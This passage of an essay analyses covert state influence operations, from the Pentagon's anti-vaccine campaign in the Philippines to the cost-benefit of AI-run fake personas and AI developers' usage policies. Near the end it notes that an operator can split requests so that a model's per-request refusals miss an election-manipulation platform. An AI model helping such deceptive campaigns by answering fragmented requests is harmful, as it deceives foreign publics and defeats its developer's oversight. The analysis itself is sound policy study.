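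The military had a real grievance. Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier had brought the virus to Wuhan, or that it had come from a US Army laboratory. Commanders also feared that China would gain political influence through its vaccines. In July 2020 the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, asked China for early access to them, and in the same speech said he would stop challenging China's claims in the South China Sea. But the campaign went well beyond rebutting the story about the soldier, and told Filipinos to distrust medicine. An officer who took part said that the United States had not shared vaccines well with its partners, "so what was left to us was to throw shade on China's".

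At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected to the campaign, arguing that a health emergency was the wrong time to spread fear. They could probably have stopped it in earlier years, but in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department when running psychological operations against China and Russia. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that its staff had easily spotted the fake accounts, and the Pentagon promised to stop its Covid propaganda but continued it.

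President Biden's National Security Council ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in the spring of 2021. Some continued through April, and other deceptive posts about Covid went on into the summer. An internal review found that commanders had too little control over their contractors. It also criticised General Dynamics IT, the main contractor, for not hiding the accounts well enough. In February 2024, the company won a new $493 million contract for clandestine influence work.

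At a Philippine Senate hearing held after Reuters published its findings, the committee's chair, Imee Marcos, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical". The Pentagon privately admitted to the Philippine government that the campaign was "misaligned with our priorities" and said that the messages had stopped in August 2021, according to Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). In public, Pentagon spokesman Pete Nguyen acknowledged posts about Sinovac but said that an initial review had found the military not responsible for the "troubling" posts that Reuters had quoted, and he wouldn't say whether contractors were responsible.

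The Pentagon has also withdrawn parts of Esper's order. Commanders now have to work closely with American diplomats in the country concerned, and they face restrictions on messages to the general population. These sensible rules would have given the six officials a much better chance of stopping the campaign.

### Whether the campaign cost lives

By June 2021 only 2.1 million Filipinos had been fully vaccinated, against a government target of 70 million, and almost 24,000 had died of Covid. Duterte was so frustrated that he threatened to jail people who refused the vaccine. Esperanza Cabral, a former health secretary, told Reuters she was sure that many Filipinos had died of Covid unnecessarily, but this does not establish how far the American campaign was to blame.

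But the low vaccination figures have other explanations. Sinovac had been available only since March, and Lawrence Gostin, a Georgetown professor who has worked with the World Health Organization, said American purchases had taken most of the vaccine supply off the world market. Filipinos had also become suspicious of vaccines after a scare over a dengue vaccine the government introduced in 2016, and many distrusted China because of the South China Sea dispute. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or how many deaths they may have caused.

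Distrust of vaccines in the Philippines has continued since the campaign ended. AFP's *Viral anti-vaccine posts weaponize Philippine inoculation fears* (2026) describes false claims that spread during a child vaccination drive, including some that wrongly blamed the vaccine for a child's illness. Health workers still vaccinated more than seven million people. There is no evidence that these rumours came from the American ones, and such rumours can easily start without a foreign military in a country that has had a recent vaccine scare.

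The campaign could have caused deaths without visibly affecting the national vaccination rate, though a low rate doesn't show that it did. Suppose, for illustration, that the posts persuaded 50,000 people not to get vaccinated, and that one in 2,000 of them died as a result. That would be 25 deaths, but 50,000 people are only about 0.07 per cent of the government's target, far too few to notice in national figures.

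Exposure of a covert operation can also cause harm. While looking for Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme as cover. Its discovery led to a backlash against an unrelated polio campaign, including attacks on health workers, which contributed to the disease's return. That was espionage rather than persuasion, but exposure could also do harm in the Philippines. The operation there stayed secret until 2024, so its exposure can't have reduced vaccination in 2021. The exposure could still make Filipinos doubt American health advice in the next epidemic.

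The campaign was disproportionate even if nobody died as a result, because proportionality should depend on what planners could reasonably have expected, and diplomats had warned them. A senior officer admitted that "we weren't looking at this from a public health perspective". Any success would also have caused harm, because Sinovac was the main vaccine available in the Philippines for about a year, and anyone the posts persuaded was less likely to get vaccinated. If the posts persuaded nobody, the military gained nothing to justify the risk.

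### A worked example

A's personas would post accurate corrections of B's lies, so persuading people wouldn't endanger anyone's health. To judge whether using them would be proportionate, A could set out its assumptions as in the example below. Every number is invented, though the share of people persuaded and the share of the effect that lasts are close to measured results.

- The personas' posts reach 500,000 voters in C.
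- One per cent of those voters give up a false belief that B had spread.
- Of these, 40 per cent still hold the corrected belief on polling day.
- There is a 20 per cent chance that somebody exposes the operation.
- If that happens, two million people in C hear about it.
- Five per cent of them stop believing accurate information from A.

The expected benefit is the number of voters who go to the polls with a corrected belief:

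500,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 2,000

The expected harm is the number of people who lose trust, multiplied by the chance of exposure:

0.2 × 2,000,000 × 0.05 = 20,000

A also has to decide how much weight to give each result. If correcting one voter's belief does as much good as losing one person's trust does harm, the total harm is ten times the benefit, and the operation is clearly disproportionate. The table shows what happens when A changes one assumption at a time.

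| Changed assumption | Voters helped | Expected loss of trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| All corrected beliefs last until polling day | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| The posts persuade 20 per cent of readers | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| The chance of exposure is 2 per cent | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Only 0.5 per cent of people who hear about it lose trust | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The posts reach only 5,000 voters | 20 | 20,000 |

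The result depends most on the share of people persuaded. Velez and colleagues' secret chatbot moved an imaginary referendum by about one point, while their open conversation moved it by 21. In this example, the operation would be unjustified at the first figure and justified at the second. The larger figure applies to people who sit through a whole conversation, whereas most people who see a post give it a few seconds, but an official who wants approval will be tempted to quote it anyway. If all 500,000 voters talked to A's personas for nine minutes, the average in the 2025 experiments, they would spend 75,000 hours doing so.

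The chance of exposure is harder to estimate, because the public learns only about operations that are exposed. But two per cent looks too low. Facebook's staff recognised the military's accounts without much trouble, and AI companies can see how their customers use their models. The share of people who would lose trust is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured it. If A thinks this share is very low, it should have some evidence, since a mistake would harm the people of C.

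The last row of the table shows why a failed operation can be worse than a successful one. Posts that few people see bring little benefit, but the harm depends on how many people hear about the scandal. Hardly anyone read the American accounts that researchers exposed in 2022, yet newspapers in many countries reported on them, so a democracy can't assume that an operation with a tiny audience is safe.

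A defender might point out that 2,000 votes could decide a close election, and Velez and colleagues make a similar point about small effects. But exposure would also do the most damage in an election that close, because the losing side could truthfully say that foreign agents had made the difference. In any case, A may count only the corrected beliefs as a benefit, not the election result it prefers.

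Correcting a belief could be worth far more in an emergency, such as the forged recording that is about to set off killings, than it is with ordinary election posts, and this could change the answer. Persuading one man to stay at home might save a life, which matters far more than one person's trust in a foreign broadcaster. In the example of the 2,000 voters, the benefits would equal the harms if each corrected belief were worth only ten times as much.

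The example also leaves out harms that are hard to count: the wrong A does to all 500,000 voters by deceiving them about who is speaking, the small chance that a message causes violence, and any loss of trust among A's own citizens. Adding these would make the personas look worse.

A could instead publish the same true material under its own name. Suppose the foreign ministry's name makes people suspicious and halves the share persuaded to 0.5 per cent. A then helps 1,000 voters instead of 2,000, but there is no secret for anyone to expose. Some readers will resent advice from a foreign government, but the harm would exceed the benefit only if more than 1,000 of them stopped trusting A.

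A could also offer an openly labelled chatbot. Few people would choose to use it, but those who did would have the long conversations that work in experiments. If 10,000 people tried it, it persuaded 20 per cent of them and 40 per cent of the effect lasted, it would help another 800 voters. The number would probably be lower, because the people in the experiments weren't talking to a foreign ministry. But telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to prevent persuasion. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

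Spreading falsehoods about B's allies would have the worst balance of benefits and harms. The 2,000 voters A persuaded would believe something untrue, so they would count as a harm. Exposure would probably also reduce trust more, because people would learn that A had lied about the facts as well as its name. If ten per cent of those who heard about it stopped believing A, the expected loss would be the trust of 40,000 people. A would take that risk without any evidence from the experiments that invented claims persuade people better than true ones.

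## Effects on the democracy's own citizens

The example of the 500,000 voters left out A's own citizens. An operation abroad can also harm the state that runs it and the people who live there, which intelligence officers call blowback. It can happen in four ways:

- Messages written for foreigners reach citizens online, in translation or through the news.
- Citizens who learn of the operation stop believing true statements from their government.
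- Officials turn tools and staff built for foreign audiences on the public at home.
- Officials come to believe their own material.

There is solid evidence that messages aimed at foreign audiences also reach a democracy's own citizens, and that governments use tools developed for foreign operations on their own citizens. The evidence about effects on trust is indirect, and the evidence that officials deceive themselves consists of a few insider accounts.

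### Messages that come home

The CIA expected its messages abroad to reach Americans. A Senate committee led by Frank Church, which investigated the agency in 1975 and 1976, found a 1967 CIA instruction that described fallout in the United States from foreign publications the agency supported as "inevitable and consequently permissible". At that time a planted story usually reached Americans only if a correspondent or an editor picked it up. Now Americans can read the original online, and a browser can translate it in a second or two.

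Some of the current material is already in English. BlueShift News, one of the seven sites that DiResta connected through General Dynamics' advertising, covers space in English. La Tilde, whose disclosure is behind a small link, also publishes in English, possibly because it plans editions for Jamaica and Guyana, as signs that Biddle found suggest. None of this shows that anyone was targeting Americans, and Entorno Diario's English posts had almost no readers. But an American looking for news of the raid on Maduro can come across La Tilde as easily as a Jamaican can.

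French influence operations abroad can also reach French citizens when they use French. In December 2020 Facebook removed more than 80 accounts that it linked to people associated with the French military. The accounts mainly targeted Mali and the Central African Republic and posted partly in French.

The citizens most likely to see such material are emigrants and their children, because they belong to the same online groups as the intended readers. Suppose that 300,000 of A's voters are emigrants from C or their children, and that one in five follows C's politics online. A's personas could then be posing as neighbours to up to 60,000 of A's own voters. The American anti-vaccine campaign ran this risk too, since more than four million people of Filipino descent live in the United States, though nobody has shown that it changed any of their minds.

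Byman and colleagues imagine the United States creating a deepfake that makes a dictator seem to be persecuting a minority. Members of that minority living in the United States would fear for their relatives and might lobby their own government because of the fabricated evidence.

### The American walls

The best-known American barrier between foreign and domestic persuasion comes from the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, which has little to do with the military. The Act authorised the State Department to broadcast and publish for foreigners. According to the Cold War Radio Museum, it did not explicitly ban distribution at home, though everyone understood that Voice of America would have no domestic role, and Congress added the ban later. In its stricter form, the rule stopped the US Information Agency, which then ran the broadcasts, from spending money to influence American opinion or distributing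 its programmes inside the country. The restrictions became "largely untenable and unenforceable", in the words of The Dispatch, once Americans could find foreign broadcasts online.

Congress dropped the ban on distribution in a 2012 amendment that became law in January 2013, but it kept the ban on influence. Under the U.S. Code, the State Department and the broadcasters still may not use their funds to influence public opinion in the United States, though they may publish material that Americans are likely to see. Guidelines from USAGM (2019), the parent agency of Voice of America, apply the same restriction to all the agency's networks.

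Some members of Congress say the amendment brought down the wall. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Representative Thomas Massie, who wants to repeal it, complains that the government uses fake news to influence Americans. He adds that the House speaker blocked a vote on a similar proposal in the 2026 defence bill. *Lee Introduces Charlie Kirk Act To Ban Government Funded Propaganda* (2025), from Senator Mike Lee's office, makes a similar case for another bill. However, that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Charlie Kirk Act* (2025), covers only material from Voice of America's parent agency and its networks.

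These bills would do nothing about Al-Fassel or La Tilde, because Smith-Mundt applies only to the State Department and the broadcasters. The bills would mostly burden organisations that already publish under their own names.

A second law, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, governs covert action, or activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve each action in a finding and report it to congressional leaders or the intelligence committees. No covert action may be "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media".

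The law bans covert action aimed at Americans, but its definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities. In 2019 Congress declared that clandestine military operations in the information environment count as traditional, even outside areas of hostilities. *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2019) points out that many of these operations would otherwise have been covert action in the ordinary sense. The ban therefore doesn't cover the Pentagon's fake accounts, which fall under separate military rules.

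| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith-Mundt Act, as amended | State Department and public broadcasters | No spending to influence opinion in the United States | Americans seeing material made for foreigners |
| Covert action statute | Any agency running a covert action | No covert action intended to influence American politics, opinion or media | Clandestine military information operations |
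| Defense Department funding ban, 2009 | The Pentagon | No spending on propaganda within the United States unless a law authorises it | Material aimed abroad that comes home |
| Yearly ban in spending bills | All agencies and their contractors | No unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" within the United States | Dispute over what counts as propaganda |
| Duty of the Pentagon's information operations adviser, 2019 | The Pentagon | A process to reduce Americans' exposure to material meant only for foreigners | Whatever exposure remains |

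The yearly ban dates from 1951, and Protect Democracy (2026), an American advocacy group, notes that officials who break it can face removal or criminal penalties. But its meaning is contested. In 2004 the government made video segments about new Medicare drug benefits that looked like ordinary television news. Congress's auditors called them covert propaganda, but the Department of Justice held that informational videos didn't break the ban. If government lawyers can read the ban that narrowly for videos aimed at Americans, it offers little protection against posts aimed at Filipinos.

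The Department of Defense's 2014 manual *Military Information Support Operations* describes these operations as "by definition directed against foreign" audiences. The same units may deliver safety messages at home after a disaster, under a civilian agency, and the manual treats that as a separate activity. This is reasonable, since residents need safety information. But it also means that the people who persuade foreigners are already authorised to address citizens, and the two jobs differ only in the instructions they are given.

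### The French wall

When the French armed forces published their doctrine on online influence in October 2021, the defence minister, Florence Parly, set two limits. The forces would not run these operations on French territory, and they would not destabilise a foreign state, for example by interfering in its elections. The second limit goes further than American law and would stop A from using its personas to sway the result of C's vote.

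France also separates the people who watch for foreign campaigns at home from those who run influence operations abroad. A civilian agency called Viginum, under the prime minister's defence secretariat, looks for foreign interference online, so soldiers have less reason to monitor the French public. But the limits on the armed forces are set by doctrine rather than statute, so a later minister could change them without a vote in parliament. Like the American rules, they also restrict where the forces direct their messages, but those messages can still reach people at home.

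### Chatbots and geography

A geographic rule worked fairly well for a shortwave transmitter pointed at Prague. It still partly works for advertising, since platforms let buyers choose countries. DiResta found that Al-Fassel's advertisements on Meta targeted Lebanon, Yemen and Egypt, so an American probably wouldn't have seen them unless somebody shared them.

A publisher can't readily limit its material to chatbot users in one country, because a chatbot draws on whatever its developer collected for training and whatever its search tool finds. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Some chatbots struggled to recognise state material when another outlet had republished it. FDD (2026) found state-aligned sources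 in 57 per cent of the answers it collected, but that count includes Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, and an answer can cite a source without endorsing it.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread, and for each wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. Six popular chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse.

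This is encouraging, but the test covered only falsehoods from adversaries, most of which fact-checkers had already examined. The American sites mostly publish true statements with a slant, which are harder to catch. DiResta counted about 31 replies in which Grok checked claims from Entorno Diario. Grok answered users' questions about whether a claim was true, but it did not identify the US government as the funder in any reply she reviewed, for any of the sites.

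The risk is greatest on subjects that few people write about, such as a stalled hospital in Bogotá. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. If A runs one of the few sites that cover a town in C, a student in A who asks a chatbot about the town may receive A's version without the notice at the foot of the page. This is mostly a prediction so far, though the Israeli-funded websites that the Washington Examiner reviewed are an attempt to influence search engines and ChatGPT in this way.

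Lawyers can still argue that nobody intended to influence the student, and most of the American rules require no more than that. Ethically this is a poor defence, because A's officials know that such influence will happen. If borders can't keep the material out, the remaining safeguard is its content. A government that puts its name on every item and publishes only what it would be willing to show its own voters has little need to worry about where the item ends up.

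### Tools that turn inward

In April 2020 the Canadian Joint Operations Command, which runs the country's military operations, drew up a pandemic information campaign aimed at Canadians. The campaign was meant to support the government's health messages and prevent civil disobedience, and it borrowed techniques the army had used in Afghanistan. Neither the cabinet nor any minister had asked for it. General Jonathan Vance, the chief of the defence staff, stopped the plan after advisers questioned whether it was legal and ethical.

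Vance asked a retired major-general, Daniel Gosselin, to investigate. Gosselin found that the commanders had believed they needed no higher approval, although the forces' policy was that such operations were meant for adversaries and had limited application at home. He found that support for these methods was "clearly a mindset" at many levels of the command, where people saw the pandemic as a chance to try them out. That autumn, reservists practising propaganda in Nova Scotia forged a letter from the provincial government about wolves on the loose. The letter got out and alarmed local residents.

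The Dutch army did something similar with surveillance. In March 2020 it set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, which gathered online material about the pandemic and public unrest, including information about Dutch protest groups. The newspaper NRC revealed this in November, and the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, halted the work. An independent commission led by the law professor Jan Brouwer reported in January 2023 that the army had no legal basis for collecting the personal data.

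There is no finding that the centre tried to change anyone's opinion, so this case is weaker evidence about persuasion than the Canadian one. Still, planning a persuasion operation begins with studying an audience, and the army was studying its own country. Jasper and colleagues, writing for the Dutch army later in 2023, treat strict Dutch privacy law as an obstacle to operations. They point out that the European rules allow exceptions for defence, which the Netherlands chose not to use in this context. Given the centre's conduct, that choice looks sensible.

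In a wartime case from Israel, a Telegram channel called "72 Virgins – Uncensored" began showing Israelis graphic footage of dead Hamas fighters in October 2023. The newspaper Haaretz reported that the army's influence department, which conducts psychological operations against enemies and foreign audiences, was running the channel. The army denied this, then admitted it in February 2024 and said the staff had acted without authorisation.

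The AI agents that the private Israeli firm IntelEye ran before an Israeli election also addressed Israelis. No evidence ties the agents to the state, but people with the skills to run them can change employers. DiResta mentions a contractor who had run some of the Pentagon's early news sites, lost the job, and went to work for Sputnik, the Russian state outlet.

AI makes this kind of misuse easier. An army that uses human staff to persuade its own citizens needs writers willing to deceive their neighbours, and some will object, as Vance's advisers did. With a system like the one US Special Operations Command wants, an army could target its own citizens by changing the country named in the instructions.

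### What exposure does to trust

There is little evidence on this question. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of telling a random half of a sample about their government's covert campaign abroad, then measuring whether they believe its next health warning. Byman and colleagues argue that exposed deception would weaken official advice on vaccines, but offer no data. According to DiResta, a similar concern lay behind the Pentagon's 2022 review, that fake personas could damage American credibility even when their content was true.

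The closest good evidence comes from medicine. For forty years the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, leaving them untreated and deceiving them about it. The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker compared older Black men with other groups, at different distances from Tuskegee, before and after the public learned of the study in 1972. They found more distrust of doctors, fewer visits and higher mortality among those most likely to identify with the victims, and estimated that Black men's life expectancy at 45 fell by up to a year and a half. Another study found that after Pakistanis learned of the CIA's fake vaccination programme, child vaccination fell more in districts with more support for Islamist parties.

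These results show that an exposed deception can make people refuse a genuine and useful service, but not that Americans would react this way to a campaign aimed at Filipinos. The men in Tuskegee were citizens whom their own government had let die, and the CIA had deceived the Pakistanis themselves. Americans who are only bystanders may care much less.

Rachel Myrick, a political scientist, ran survey experiments on secrecy in American foreign policy and found that whether an operation succeeded mattered much more to people than whether leaders had kept it secret. Long-run polling doesn't settle whether revelations about covert operations reduce trust in government. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from 77 per cent in 1964 to 36 per cent in 1974, but that was before the Church committee published its findings, and Vietnam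 and Watergate explain much of the decline.

Most citizens will therefore probably be indifferent, but people who have a reason to identify with the targets, such as Filipino Americans, may remember the operations. These are often the communities that governments find hardest to reach in an epidemic. People can also suspect the wrong country, as when one reader took Al-Fassel for an Israeli outlet.

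### Officials who believe their own material

In 1981 the journalist Claire Sterling argued in *The Terror Network* that the Soviet Union was behind much of the world's terrorism. William Casey, the new CIA director, admired the book. Melvin Goodman, then a CIA analyst of Soviet affairs, later recalled that he and his colleagues tried to warn Casey that some of the book's evidence came from stories the CIA itself had planted in the European press.

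That account comes from a single critic of Casey, but the CIA took the danger seriously. The Church committee reported that the agency had arrangements to keep senior officials elsewhere in the government from mistaking its unattributed propaganda for news, but no such arrangements protected the public or Congress.

AI personas could mislead the officials who deploy them, even if those officials never read a planted story. A's analysts probably use software to follow opinion in C. If A's personas post 40,000 replies a day and the software can't identify them, the minister's weekly summary will count them as voters. She might conclude that C's people are turning against B and approve more such operations. The analysts could remove the accounts from their data if they had a list, but the people running a secret programme will want few others to have it. An ally's analysts wouldn't have the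 list.

Contractors and commanders also have an incentive to believe that the work succeeds. A campaign with 67 million views sounds impressive in a briefing, even if the views were bought. An amendment that became law in January 2021, now in a note to the U.S. Code, requires the Pentagon to have the operations' effects measured by a body independent of the people who run them. Independent measurement is the right remedy, but it would be hard, as Velez and colleagues' difficulty in detecting small effects shows.

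### Whether oversight contains the harm

Defenders can reply that these are failures of supervision. Vance stopped the Canadian plan, Bijleveld halted the Dutch centre, and the Pentagon now limits what its commanders may do without consulting diplomats. On this view, a democracy with good rules can run operations abroad and keep its own citizens safe.

The defenders' reply is strongest when the tools are aimed at the democracy's own citizens. That is a clear breach, somebody has to decide to do it, and colleagues can recognise it and object. But in the Dutch and Israeli cases, journalists rather than supervisors exposed the conduct, and the Israeli army at first denied it. In Canada, officers stopped the plan themselves, which is the best evidence for the defenders' position.

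Oversight of operations aimed abroad has worked less well. Many of the Pentagon's news sites kept running after the 2014 funding cut, and its Covid posts continued after Facebook's warning. Under the 2019 law, the Pentagon must brief the armed services and appropriations committees on clandestine information operations at least once a quarter. A's personas would send 3.6 million replies in ninety days, and an entire election campaign could begin and end between two briefings. Chesney thinks the law is broadly sensible but says that omitting a 48-hour reporting rule, like the one for sensitive cyber operations, was probably a mistake.

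There is pressure to supervise influence operations less. Another essay in Small Wars Journal complains that by the time officials approve a message, "the riots will have already started", and welcomes new American strategies that give influence more weight. The complaint is understandable, but some delays come from justified objections, like those of the six diplomats who opposed the anti-vaccine campaign.

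Even perfect supervision would leave two of the problems in place. A's voters could still read what A's personas post in public. A committee that meets in secret also can't prevent the loss of trust when the operation is exposed, since citizens may object most to their representatives having known about it. The publicity principle therefore protects citizens at home as well as readers abroad.

Signed corrections avoid nearly all of this. A voter in A who comes across one learns what her government is telling C, and can complain if she thinks it is slanted. The invented neighbours would deceive her about C's opinions while she is deciding whether to support A's policy there. The falsehoods about B's allies are worse, because she might vote for sanctions, or even a war, over a crime her own government made up.

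## What it does to AI developers' usage policies

A government that wants to run invented personas needs a model to write for them, but most of the leading AI companies forbid this in their usage policies, the rules that set out what customers may do with their models. A customer who breaks these rules can lose access. If A's officials rent a model for their campaign in C, the model's developer must either enforce the ban against a friendly democracy or make an exception for it.

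### What the policies forbid

Anthropic's current rules took effect on 12 November 2026. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company says it had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already banned this in separate rules on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, and has now gathered those clauses into one section, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". Users may not obscure who is behind a message, amplify material through fake accounts, or build tools for such campaigns.

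The ban covers hidden sources as well as false content, so it rules out A's invented neighbours even if every post is true. On this point it is stricter than Skerker's checklist, which tests only whether the content is deceptive. A could still use Claude to draft signed corrections.

Anthropic's early policies banned all lobbying and campaign material. According to its *Usage policy update* (2025), users complained that this also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing, so the company narrowed the ban to uses that were deceptive or disruptive or that targeted voters. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in 2026 the company also dropped its rule against using personal data to target voters. Anthropic now restricts dishonest persuasion rather than political persuasion in general, which is roughly what defenders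 of open persuasion want. But a signed message can still exploit a reader's fears, and dropping the targeting rule makes that easier.

Rijo describes two more changes that matter for state-funded websites. Anthropic no longer treats automatically generated articles for the public as a high-risk use, which required human review and a notice that AI was involved, so a site like La Tilde would face fewer such requirements. Anthropic also now bans customers from using Claude to manipulate the sources that search engines and chatbots draw on. That ban could apply to a network like the Israeli-funded sites of Clock Tower X, even though each site carries a notice naming its sponsor. There is no evidence that either operation uses Claude.

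The table compares Anthropic's rules with those of four other developers. The dates matter because companies revise these documents often.

| Developer and version | Rules on deceptive persuasion | Room for governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No hiding who is behind a message, no fake accounts, no building tools for such campaigns | Contracts with selected agencies, under terms it published in 2025 |
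| OpenAI, October 2025 | No deceiving or manipulating people, no impersonation, no interference in elections at home or abroad | National security and intelligence work needs the company's approval |
| Google, December 2024 | No impersonating people, or passing off AI material as human work, in order to deceive | Exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm |
| Meta, for its downloadable Llama models, 2024 | No disinformation, fake engagement or passing off output as human | American national security agencies since November 2024, and some allies later |
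| xAI, 2025 | Mostly general duties to obey the law and avoid harming people | Separate government contracts |

A's personas would clearly break the first four sets of rules. OpenAI's might also prohibit some of A's signed material, because the company bans political campaigning, and a signed post backing a candidate in C would probably count. xAI's rules would do the least to stop the personas, since the operation may well be legal.

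### Exceptions for governments

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* let the company sign contracts that adapted its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", provided it judged the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* says the company may, for example, allow foreign intelligence analysis for carefully selected agencies, while all its other restrictions remain, including the one on disinformation campaigns.

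Some readers take this promise to mean that no government customer may use Claude for disinformation. Others point out that the page gives one example of an agreement, so the promise may cover only agreements of that kind, and Anthropic could lift the ban in a different contract. The wording allows both readings.

Evidence from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives the sceptics some support. The help page lists malicious cyber operations among the uses that remain banned. Yet the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that by January 2026 the policy for military users permitted offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could answer that an operation ordered by a lawful authority isn't malicious. But a government could say the same about persuasion, and claim that its personas aren't spreading disinformation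 because their posts are accurate or defensive. Anthropic's older ban on fake personas left a similar opening, since it applied to people acting "without consent or legal right". None of this shows that the company ever approved an influence operation, but an outsider can't tell from the public page whether it would.

Before making an exception, Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, the agency's legal authority and willingness to keep talking to the company, the safeguards in place, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces. The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines would have done badly on the last two, because commanders bypassed objecting diplomats and supervised their contractors poorly. But Anthropic would have had to learn this from the agency itself. The factors also mostly concern the customer, so A could satisfy nearly all of them without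 anyone asking what voters in C would think.

### The Pentagon dispute of 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had dedicated versions called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new internal platform, and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

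On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems through suppliers. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without its usage restrictions.

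Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. His statement (Anthropic, 2026) also listed military work the company was proud to support, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In March, Anthropic still described its objections as "two narrow exceptions".

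Neither exception protects foreign publics from deception. The contract Anthropic was willing to sign would apparently have let the military use Claude to run personas abroad, as long as its lawyers approved. That is consistent with Amodei's worries about weapons that fail and a government that spies on its own people. The dispute is therefore not proof that the company would refuse to help with covert persuasion.

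Other developers accepted the Pentagon's standard of all lawful purposes. xAI had agreed to it for classified work earlier in February. OpenAI announced a deal on the day Anthropic's talks collapsed, accepting the standard while stating limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Google reportedly agreed to similar "lawful" wording in April. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's stated limits covered influence operations.

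On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The military used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). The Pentagon formally applied the label in early March. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two statutes.

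The courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had no evidence that the company would or could sabotage a deployed model. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under a 2018 supply chain law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges wrote that balancing the risks was a job for the president and the secretary.

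On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees to a rehearing, the September ruling keeps Claude out of the military's systems. Having lost its Pentagon business over two limits, Anthropic has little commercial reason to insist on another about foreign voters, and its competitors have even less.

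### How companies enforce the bans

Companies have enforced these rules most visibly against commercial sellers. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts run by STOIC, a political campaign firm in Tel Aviv. STOIC had used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments about the war in Gaza, which fake accounts posted on Instagram, Facebook and X. It had also begun to post about India's election, criticising the ruling party. Meta removed several hundred related Facebook accounts, some of which posed as Jewish students and African Americans.

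A week later, the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and spent about $2 million on it. The ministry denied this. If the report is right, the two companies had exposed a democracy's operation but named only its contractor, and journalists identified the customer.

In a more recent case, an Istanbul technology company built an election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic eventually shut off its access, but the campaign had still reached Category Two on Nimmo's scale. A refusal blocks only one request. Someone building a platform can ask for a scheduling tool or a database of accounts without mentioning an election, and a model that processes each request separately has little basis for refusing. People have to review the whole account to spot the pattern.

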